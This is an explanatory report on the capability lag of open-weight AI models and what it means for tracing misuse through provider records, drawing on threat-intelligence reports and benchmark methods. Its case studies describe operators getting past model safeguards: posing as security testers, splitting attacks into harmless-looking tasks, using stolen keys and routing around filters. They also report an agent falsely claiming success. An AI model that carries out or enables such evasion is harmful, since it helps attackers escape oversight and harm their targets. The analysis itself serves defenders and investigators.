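# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, and what that means for tracing prohibited uses

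## Why tracing misuse depends on who runs the model

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use it only through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most have been closed, and the best open-weight models have trailed them by some months. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements that the research group Epoch AI keeps updating, estimated the gap at about four months in May 2026.

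That delay matters for law enforcement and arms control. When someone uses an AI model to hack a company or make an illegal image, investigators want to know which model was used and who instructed it. Whether a record of that exists depends mostly on whose computers ran the model.

Hosted use means running a model on servers that a provider controls. Self-hosted use means running downloaded weights on hardware the user controls, with no model provider in between. A closed model is always hosted, unless someone steals the weights, but an open-weight model can be hosted or self-hosted. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open-weight models from the cloud, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request to one of these companies is attached to a customer account, just as a request to OpenAI is. Someone who uses an open-weight model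 through such a service therefore leaves records that someone who downloads the same model and runs it at home does not.

### What a provider can hold

Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI, for example, collects a ChatGPT user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also collects the user's prompts and uploaded files, the IP address they came from, the date and time of each request, and device identifiers.

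Different terms cover businesses and programmers, who mostly reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For these customers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out. By contrast, Anthropic now requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention if they want to use its most capable models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless. A provider may therefore hold only some of the records listed above, depending on the customer and the contract.

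Police obtain these records through legal process. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), American authorities need a subpoena, court order or similar for account details and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations. They can also ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they complete that process. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 224 requests for account details and 75 for content in the second half of 2025. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 for the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of investigation, so they show that authorities use the process but give little indication of how often it catches misuse of a model.

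### What disappears with a download

When users host a model themselves, they copy the weights onto a machine with enough graphics processors to run them. No request goes to another company, so there is no provider account or per-request payment, and the only logs are those the user's own software writes to the user's own disk. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI agents, compared four ways of deploying an agent and judged the externally visible traces of a fully local one to be "close to zero". An agent that runs on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a hosted model produces a stream of connections to a known provider's address.

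The developer loses more than the log. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets out which controls go when the weights do. The developer of a closed model can:

- monitor use, and detect and disrupt misuse;
- run classifiers, which are automated filters on what goes in and what comes out;
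- ban users, and decide who gets access at all;
- strengthen safeguards as people find ways around them;
- withdraw the model.

All of these measures depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to use them, because copies can circulate and run on private systems that nobody monitors. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

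*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments after release or trace a given misuse to its source. One such developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Z.AI's GLM models are among the strongest open-weight ones. The framework also notes that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

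A developer can ask people for contact details before they download a model, which produces a list of who obtained it from the official page. But as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, this does nothing to constrain what those people do afterwards, and models also spread through file-sharing sites and private forums where nobody keeps a list.

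### Which model, and which operator

Attribution here means identifying which model an operation used and who operated it. Researchers on authorship treat these as separate tasks. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), for instance, distinguishes identifying the human author of a piece of code from identifying the language model that generated it. The text or code an operation leaves behind can help identify the model but is almost no help in identifying the operator.

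In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave the same 799 open-ended prompts to eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple classifier to identify which model had written each answer. The classifier was right about 81% of the time on the raw answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every answer in full, cut words from the beginning and end, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to about 56%, still well above chance, which suggests that a model's distinctive habits extend beyond formatting.

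But the classifier only had to choose among eight candidates. An investigator has no such list and must also consider privately modified versions of open-weight models. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test set for detecting AI-written code, targets the model family because it treats attribution to individual models as increasingly impractical as the number of models grows. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attack script full of tutorial-style comments, including a made-up severity score. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped the attacker, but about which model, they reported only that they did not believe it was Google's own Gemini.

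Developers can also embed watermark patterns in a model's weights so that copies remain recognisable (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Suppose an investigator could use such a watermark to identify the model perfectly. If the model is closed, the investigator knows which company's logs to search and can use them to find the account, but if it is open-weight, the investigator knows only that the operator is one of the people who have a copy.

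### One operation, run twice

In a hypothetical case, a man wants to extort money from a freight company. On 1 March he starts an AI agent, a program that describes the situation to a model, receives the next command, runs it, and reports the result to the model. The agent sends its commands through a server he has rented under a false name. On 9 March it copies the staff database, and on 12 March he sends a ransom letter that the model drafted. The company calls the police the same day.

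In the first version, the attacker uses a hosted model. His agent has sent every step of its reasoning to the provider as requests, including the names of the company's internal servers and the error messages they returned. The investigator does not know this yet. Chocron and colleagues call her problem an observability gap, because the victim can see the attack but not the account behind it, while the provider can see the account but not the attack. She also cannot simply demand the records. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires a request to identify the account unambiguously.

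She does have a distinctive string (the name of a payroll server) and the minute at which the agent probed it. If a provider agrees to search its logs for that string around that minute, it finds the session and the account it belongs to. She should ask soon, because with 30-day retention the prompts of 1 March disappear at the end of the month unless someone has asked the provider to preserve them. Chocron and colleagues propose a planned version of this search, in which an authorised party plants a unique phrase where the agent will read it and then asks providers to look for it.

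In the second version of the scenario, he downloaded an open-weight model in February and runs it on a workstation in his spare room. Assuming for now that the model is good enough for the job, the freight company receives the same commands at the same times from the same rented server, but there is no model provider to contact.

| Evidence | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, times and source address in the company's own logs | Yes | Yes |
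| The attack script and the ransom letter | Yes | Yes |
| Which model he used | In the provider's logs | An estimate from style |
| Account name, payment details, network addresses | From the provider, with a subpoena | None |
| Prompts and outputs | From the provider, with a warrant, if it still has them | On his workstation, if he kept them |
| His other targets | Probably in the same account | Only on his workstation |

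The police may still catch him by following the ransom payment or the rented server, as they would have done before language models existed. The workstation may then hold excellent evidence, but they have to find him before they can seize it, whereas the provider's records could have helped them find him. However, the account with the provider may be under a false name, as the server rental is.

### Which uses are prohibited

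A prohibited use is one that an international agreement, a law or a provider's terms forbid, and the three differ in whom they bind. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing or producing biological weapons, whatever tools they use. A provider's terms bind its customers, and the usual penalty is losing the account, which has no effect on someone who never had one.

Criminal laws that name AI are recent and have focused on sexual images. Mai and colleagues report that in England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a program intended for making child sexual abuse material. They add that in the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of a person without consent, but not to create or possess them. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus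 final green light* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned, subject to conditions, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Distribution happens publicly or between people, so it leaves evidence, but possession and creation can happen entirely on one person's computer. A provider that hosts the model can catch an attempt at creation when the prompt arrives. Mai and colleagues note that if people run the model themselves, developers can use watermarks to trace images that circulate but cannot directly investigate what people make in private.

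### The argument

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for people who defend computer networks. The argument about tracing puts the same number to another use. It runs:

1. A provider's records can tie hosted use to its user.
2. No such records tie self-hosted use of open weights to its user.
3. Some prohibited uses need more capability than open-weight models have.
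4. The measured lag shows which uses these are and how long each remains so.

Therefore the lag gauges what attribution through providers is still worth.

If only premises 1 and 2 held, provider records would help trace only careless people, because a careful person would download a model. Under premise 3, a careful person might still use a hosted model. Every use has a capability threshold, the lowest level of model capability at which it becomes practical for a given actor. If the best hosted model meets the threshold and the best open-weight model does not, the use is hosted-only, and anyone who attempts it with AI has to leave records with a provider. Chocron and colleagues think this is part of why malicious operators, including the suspected Chinese state group that ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's Claude Code, stay with hosted models today.

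Premise 4 makes this measurable. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Suppose a kind of intrusion first becomes practical with a closed model released in January, and the lag is six months. Until about July, anyone who wants AI to carry out that intrusion must go through a provider. After that, they can use an open-weight model on their own hardware. Meanwhile, newer closed models may have made other intrusions practical, and those would be hosted-only at first, so the list of hosted-only uses can keep changing even if the lag stays constant. If the lag were zero, the list would be empty, and providers' records would cover only people who used a hosted model when they didn't need to.

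## Whether hosted use is traceable and open-weight use is not

The evidence that hosted use is traceable comes mostly from providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on malicious operations they find among their own users, which give some idea of what providers can prove from account records. Evidence that open-weight use is untraceable is thinner, since people who run a model privately don't publish reports on their own use.

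### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation run through Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they had broken into a handful of these.

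Investigators could see from the requests that the operators had told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than any human could type. From this tempo and the pattern of activity, Anthropic concluded that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Far more data went into the model than text came out, a sign that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Investigators could also see Claude's mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

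The provider could see attempts on about 30 organisations and recognise them as one campaign, whereas a victim would have seen only the break-in at its own organisation. The provider alerted some of those affected.

The report has much less on who the operators were. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but the company's report does not explain how it linked the accounts to the Chinese state. The report names no victims and lists no technical indicators (the network addresses, domains and file fingerprints that other security teams could look for in their own logs). Outsiders could therefore check very little. Anthropic also acknowledged that it sees only what happens on Claude, so the group may have used other models too.

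### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, is easier to check. It lists domains, addresses or social media accounts for many of its cases, and several of the cases match what other investigators had found.

One actor used Claude to run much of an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the actor's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. One of the methods delivered malware through hotel wifi, and Microsoft had already published its own account of that method in July 2026.

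Providers can trace use to individuals. In another espionage case, Anthropic placed the operators in the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

Users can reveal who they are in what they type, even when their account details are false. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions signed up using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. A provider that kept only the sign-up details would have had a foreign phone number and a misleading address.

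The firmness of the attributions varies a great deal from case to case, and so does the outside evidence:

| Operation in Anthropic's 2026 report | Conclusion about the operator | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy for Russian state media | High confidence that the text went to state outlets | A Sputnik Africa post matches Claude's output exactly |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Coordinator for a Russian influence organisation | An investigative group gave the tip and confirmed identities |
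| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency; clients unknown | The sites themselves, of which Anthropic lists a sample |
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Low confidence: a contractor for Chinese state security | No outside source cited |
| Specification for an anti-torpedo weapon | Probably a Chinese defence manufacturer, not identified | No outside source cited |
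| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Real identity unknown | OpenAI had tipped Anthropic off |

OpenAI's reports include a simple example of a provider's records matching outside evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. Someone had registered at least one account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the company's ban on a cluster of accounts linked to a network of Chinese origin that secretly campaigned against new data centres in the United States and targeted Chinese people living abroad.

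Google also investigates break-ins for other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its May 2026 report draws on those investigations as well as on Gemini and its own research. That month, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that. But it has account records only for its own models, so when an attacker uses another model, Google's analysts have to work from the code and the traces on the victim's network.

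Finding misuse is also easier than identifying the person responsible. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators flagged them. Its *Threat Intelligence* page says the company works out who is behind an activity "where the evidence allows". Anthropic can ban an account without knowing who runs it, so the 832 bans measure how much misuse it found, and the number of those accounts with a known operator is unknown.

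### Where a provider's records run out

Records most often mislead because the account belongs to someone else. Programs reach a model with an API key, which works like a password and charges each request to its owner. Anthropic reports that one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed these requests in with the owners' normal traffic. The billing details would have led to a victim of theft. The requests still exposed the operation, including 42 targets and at least 14 successful break-ins, but the published report doesn't name the attacker.

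Resellers cause a similar problem by buying access, often with false identities, and selling it to people the provider has banned or does not serve. One such account passed on tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic could read the application and trace the account to the reseller. To identify the customer, an investigator would need the reseller's own records, if there are any.

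Some providers don't store prompts and answers, and others agree by contract not to. Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic noticed the platform because an automated filter had blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The company banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners that retained no data.

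National borders limit what investigators can get, even when the records are complete. A subpoena works on companies within the issuing court's reach, so a provider in Beijing has little reason to answer a prosecutor in Virginia, and the same is true in reverse. If a state runs a closed model on its own servers for its own agencies, the provider and the suspect are the same party. Even if the state keeps excellent logs, investigators abroad would need a spy or a defector to see them.

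The evidence supports Premise 1, which is only that records *can* tie hosted use to a user. Providers have repeatedly used their records to uncover operations, describe them in detail and link attacks on different victims. They have less consistently identified the organisation behind an operation, and have named individuals only occasionally. An actor who plans well can make identification even less likely. But owners cancel stolen keys and resellers lose accounts, so staying hidden on a hosted service takes continuing effort, and each new account is another chance to make a mistake.

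### Renting an open-weight model

Premise 2 does not cover people who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, because these companies can keep records too.

Anthropic saw how much such records can contain while investigating distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and keeping exchanges for training. As a result, prompts from users who had chosen Chinese models ended up in an American company's records. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of its users, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and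 asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

The requests would have stayed on Chinese servers if the developers had not forwarded them. When people use these models through the developer's own service, it is probably normal that somebody has the records but a foreign investigator cannot get them. The same weights are available from American and European hosts, which are subject to the courts there.

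A third option is to rent a bare server with graphics processors and load the weights oneself. The cloud company has a record of who paid and when the machine was running, but normally no log of prompts. Anthropic reports that a Russia-based team writing software for a swarm of attack drones rented such a server to train models. Renting a server leaves less evidence than using an inference company, but more than running the model on one's own computer.

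Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much open-weight use runs through inference companies. Download counts cannot provide one, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a thousand people. So it is not known how much open-weight use is missing from every provider's records.

### What it takes to run the largest models

Much open-weight use may go through hosts, because the best open-weight models are enormous. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Users can shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, but this usually reduces quality somewhat. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes.

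All of this should fit in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so the compressed weights alone would fill 44 of them. A server with eight 192-gigabyte data-centre processors has about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves very little room for the text the model is working on. In practice the operator would want a second server or newer processors, and such machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The operator could keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory, but an agent that has to take hundreds of steps may then be too slow to be useful.

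Large models of this kind use only some of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model in the series, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog about running models at home. This reduces the computation but not the storage, because the next token uses a different selection of parameters. The blog says that the model's weights are open but its hardware requirements limit who can run it.

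The extortionist in the earlier example ran a downloaded model on a workstation at home. That workstation could not have run Kimi K3, which needs servers. A government agency, a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy those servers. The extortionist would have to rent servers, use a hosting service that might keep records, or settle for a smaller model.

### More than one lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long people have to wait for that smaller model. It compared closed frontier models with open-weight ones that fit on a single gaming card costing under $2,500, using two sets of exam-style questions, a combined index and a ranking based on users' votes. The small models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. On the combined index, for example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 in late July 2025, while OpenAI's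 o1, from just under eight months earlier, scored 52. On GPQA Diamond, one of the question sets, the same Qwen3 model still trailed o1, scoring 71 to o1's 75.

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and Epoch's running list of findings on open models had no newer estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026.

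Neoteric (2026), another blog on local AI, provides a partial update. In April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one graphics card and scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released six days earlier, scored 87.6%. The blog puts the gap a year before at more than 25 points. This suggests that small models have been gaining on closed ones at programming, but it is a single benchmark, and a difference in scores on one date does not show how many months behind the smaller model is.

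The delay that matters for tracing therefore depends on what hardware someone can get:

| From the closed frontier to... | Estimated lag | Who can then do without a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight release | Four months on average since January 2026 | States, companies and others with data-centre hardware |
| A release that a small group can run on its own equipment | No published estimate | Groups with one or a few good servers |
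| A release that fits a single gaming card | 6 to 12 months, as of August 2025 | Most individuals |

People usually quote the first figure, from Epoch AI. Suppose a closed model reaches some capability in January. On these averages, an open-weight model reaches it in May, and a government laboratory can run that model the same week. An individual may have to wait until between July and the following January for a version that runs at home. Until then, the individual can use the large open-weight model only on someone else's computers. This extends the period in which records exist, but after May inference companies and server-rental firms hold them as well as the frontier developers. Some of these companies may not look for misuse, and an investigator has many more of them to ask.

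### Which models malicious operators choose

Investigators increasingly find operations that use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites a Chinese influence operator as an example of how such actors may turn to different models at different stages. CyberScoop reported that suspected Chinese hackers had asked ChatGPT how to set up the same workflows with DeepSeek.

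Some prohibited uses already involve open-weight models. According to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks*, Google's November 2025 report covers at least five families of malware that call a language model while running, and the models they use include Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. Anthropic found that a China-based defence researcher ran a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude. The researcher built software for choosing which air defences to attack, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan.

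The clearest example of someone using a hosted model to build a tool and local models to run it is in Mali. A consultant there used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and it writes reports on people with language models that run on the service's own premises. Anthropic found and banned the consultant's account, which stopped him from using Claude for further design work but did not affect the system already in place. A provider may therefore have records of how someone built a tool but none of how anyone uses it. In this case, the records of how the system was built were enough to expose the project.

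Still, the actors in these reports keep coming back to Claude and ChatGPT, often at considerable trouble, though most of the cases suggest that they don't need them. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The actors used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One criminal group did want something better than it had, and tried more than a dozen ways of getting into an unreleased Claude model, without success.

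One researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, because filters on the stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic discovered the activity a year after Sonnet 4's release in May 2025. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so by then the researcher could have used one stronger than Sonnet 4, at least on general benchmarks. Instead, the researcher connected to an American company through a disguised address for weeks.

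Price does not explain such choices. In tests by AISI, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although someone with a stolen API key pays nothing for any of them. Convenience is a more likely reason. Hosted models come with good agent software, they need no hardware, and many people already use them for their ordinary work. Some actors may also think the risk is small, since the usual penalty is a ban and they can open another account. Chocron and colleagues may be right that malicious operators stay with hosted models partly for their capability. But continued use is evidence of a preference, which can change quickly if providers get better at identifying people or if the police begin to arrest them.

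The reports are also a skewed sample. Anthropic sees people who use Claude, and OpenAI sees people who use ChatGPT. Both learn about self-hosted models mainly when a user mentions one or connects it to a hosted model. Someone who has only used downloaded weights would not appear in either company's account records, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

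## How the lag is measured, and why the estimates differ

People usually quote a lag of four months, but other estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Some of the spread reflects real changes in the lag, which shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows again until the next one. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. When DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026, the company's own test results put it about two months behind the American frontier. A week later, US government testers put the same model eight months behind.

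### Months and points

Open-weight and closed models can be compared on a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side. One line shows the best closed model released by each date, and a lower line shows the best open-weight model. The capability lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, in months, and the score gap is the vertical distance on a given date, in points.

The score gap and the lag can change separately. If no company releases anything for three months, the score gap stays the same but the lag grows by three months, because the closed model that the best open-weight model matches is three months older. If a company releases a far better closed model tomorrow, the score gap jumps but the lag barely changes.

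A gap in points also depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same nine benchmarks. Their average scores were 2 percentage points apart on the three mathematics contests, but 35 points apart on three other tests (hacking puzzles, rewriting software in another programming language, and abstract reasoning). Both models scored near the maximum on the mathematics contests, and GPT-5.5 got everything right in one of them, so those contests could hardly show a large difference even if there was one.

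Averages of raw scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 and by 3.3 points in its July 2026 report, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Open-weight models improved a lot in 2024, but part of the narrowing may be because both kinds of model were approaching the maximum score.

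### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers also rarely test models on the same benchmarks. A benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 is too easy for the models of 2026 to show differences between them, so researchers keep replacing benchmarks. Item response theory (IRT), a method from school and psychological testing, makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks by estimating the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

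CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability pulls ahead and falls towards zero as difficulty does. With two made-up models and two kinds of task, the formula gives:

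| | Tasks of difficulty 0 | Tasks of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model B, ability 2 | 88% | 50% |

Suppose model C was tested only on the harder tasks and solved 27% of them. Its ability must be about 1, so it would probably solve about 73% of the easier tasks. Chaining such comparisons lets us compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand either, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results.

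Model B's odds of success are about 2.7 times model A's on both kinds of task. CAISI reports ability on a different scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

That prediction assumes that a more able model has the same advantage on every task, and the results don't fit this assumption well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three mathematics contests. But it scored 199 points lower overall because it was far behind on hacking, software rewriting and abstract reasoning. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas, and would have found a smaller gap if it had given more weight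 to mathematics.

### How Epoch AI gets from scores to months

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmark scores instead of single questions. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The top model in May 2026 was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.

To turn these scores into a lag, Epoch AI went day by day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers:

1. took the open-weight model with the highest ECI at that point;
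2. compared it with each model that had led the index up to then;
3. decided which of those leaders it had plausibly caught up with;
4. found the most recent date on which one of those leaders was still in front, and counted the days since.

They then averaged the daily results.

Deciding which models have caught up is difficult because every ECI score is uncertain. A model might look strong only because it happened to be tested on benchmarks that suited it. Epoch AI therefore uses the bootstrap. The researchers draw a new data set at random from their collection of benchmark scores, so that some scores appear more than once and others drop out. They then recalculate every model's ECI, and repeat this many times.

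The comparison is paired, which means that the models are compared within each resample. Suppose one resample gives an open-weight model 149 and a closed model 152, and another gives them 154 and 157. The closed model leads by three points in both resamples. The models' ranges, 149 to 154 and 152 to 157, overlap only because both scores rose together, so comparing the ranges alone could make the models seem tied.

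Under Epoch AI's rule, an open-weight model has plausibly caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples, so a closed model that wins 94 times out of 100 counts as matched. This rule favors open-weight models, especially when the data are noisy. With fewer benchmark results per model, the scores would vary more, open-weight models would win more resamples by luck, and the estimated lag would fall even if the models were unchanged.

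With this rule, the average lag is four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher ECI than the closed one. The average score gap is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That is more than twice as long as four months. The main reason for the mismatch is probably that Epoch AI gives open-weight models the benefit of the doubt when it measures the lag in months but not when it measures it in points. The six-month figure is closer to what the score gap implies.

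The choice of rule depends on which mistake is worse. An investigator who wants to argue that an operation must have used a closed model should use the generous rule, because it is less likely to rule out open-weight models. The stricter rule is more useful for estimating when most users could switch to open-weight models without losing much.

### Is the lag growing?

TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported in November 2024 that Epoch AI estimated open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months and the score gap at about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which published the four-month estimate, said the gap had widened slightly.

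The evidence for that widening is weak. The more exact figure for 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so four months is well within the interval. The calculation also changed. In 2025 the researchers took each level of ECI that open-weight models had reached since January 2023, measured how much earlier a closed model had reached it, and averaged across levels. In 2026 they averaged across days and covered only five months.

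Points are also not quite comparable between versions of the index, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which changes the scores of old models. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 data and less than three points below it in the May 2026 data, although neither model had changed. A rise in the gap from 7 points to 8 between two versions therefore means very little.

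### One model, several answers

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI of 151.6 was the highest of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's May data. How far behind it was depends on which earlier leader it counts as having matched, and on when the clock starts:

| Latest leader that Kimi K2.6 matches | Released | ECI | Days from that model's release to Kimi K2.6 | Days from the next leader's release to Kimi K2.6 |
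|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 195 | 153 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 153 | 130 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 130 | 74 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 74 | 60 |

Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 matches GPT-5 Pro and falls 1.9 points short of Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI counts the lag from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on the index from GPT-5 Pro, and gets 153 days, or five months. Counting from GPT-5 Pro's own release gives more than six months.

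The 5% rule probably gives a shorter lag. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The lag falls to 130 days if Gemini 3 Pro counts as matched, and to 74 days if GPT-5.2 Pro does too. The published data don't show which models the rule would count as matched, because Epoch AI publishes each model's interval separately rather than the paired resamples. Overlapping intervals don't establish that two models are tied, and Kimi K2.6's interval overlaps even with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later.

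So estimates of the lag for one model on one index can reasonably range from about two and a half months to more than six. The lag changes in jumps because the frontier advances in jumps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks. Counting one more or one fewer leader as matched can therefore change the lag by a month or two.

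The lag also grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. By 28 May, when Epoch AI's window closed, no open-weight model in its data had overtaken Kimi K2.6, so the strict lag had grown from 153 days to 191. An average over many days includes this waiting time, unlike a figure for the day of release.

### What others have found

CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick ones that made the model look bad. It ran the downloaded weights on rented servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked. Overall, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

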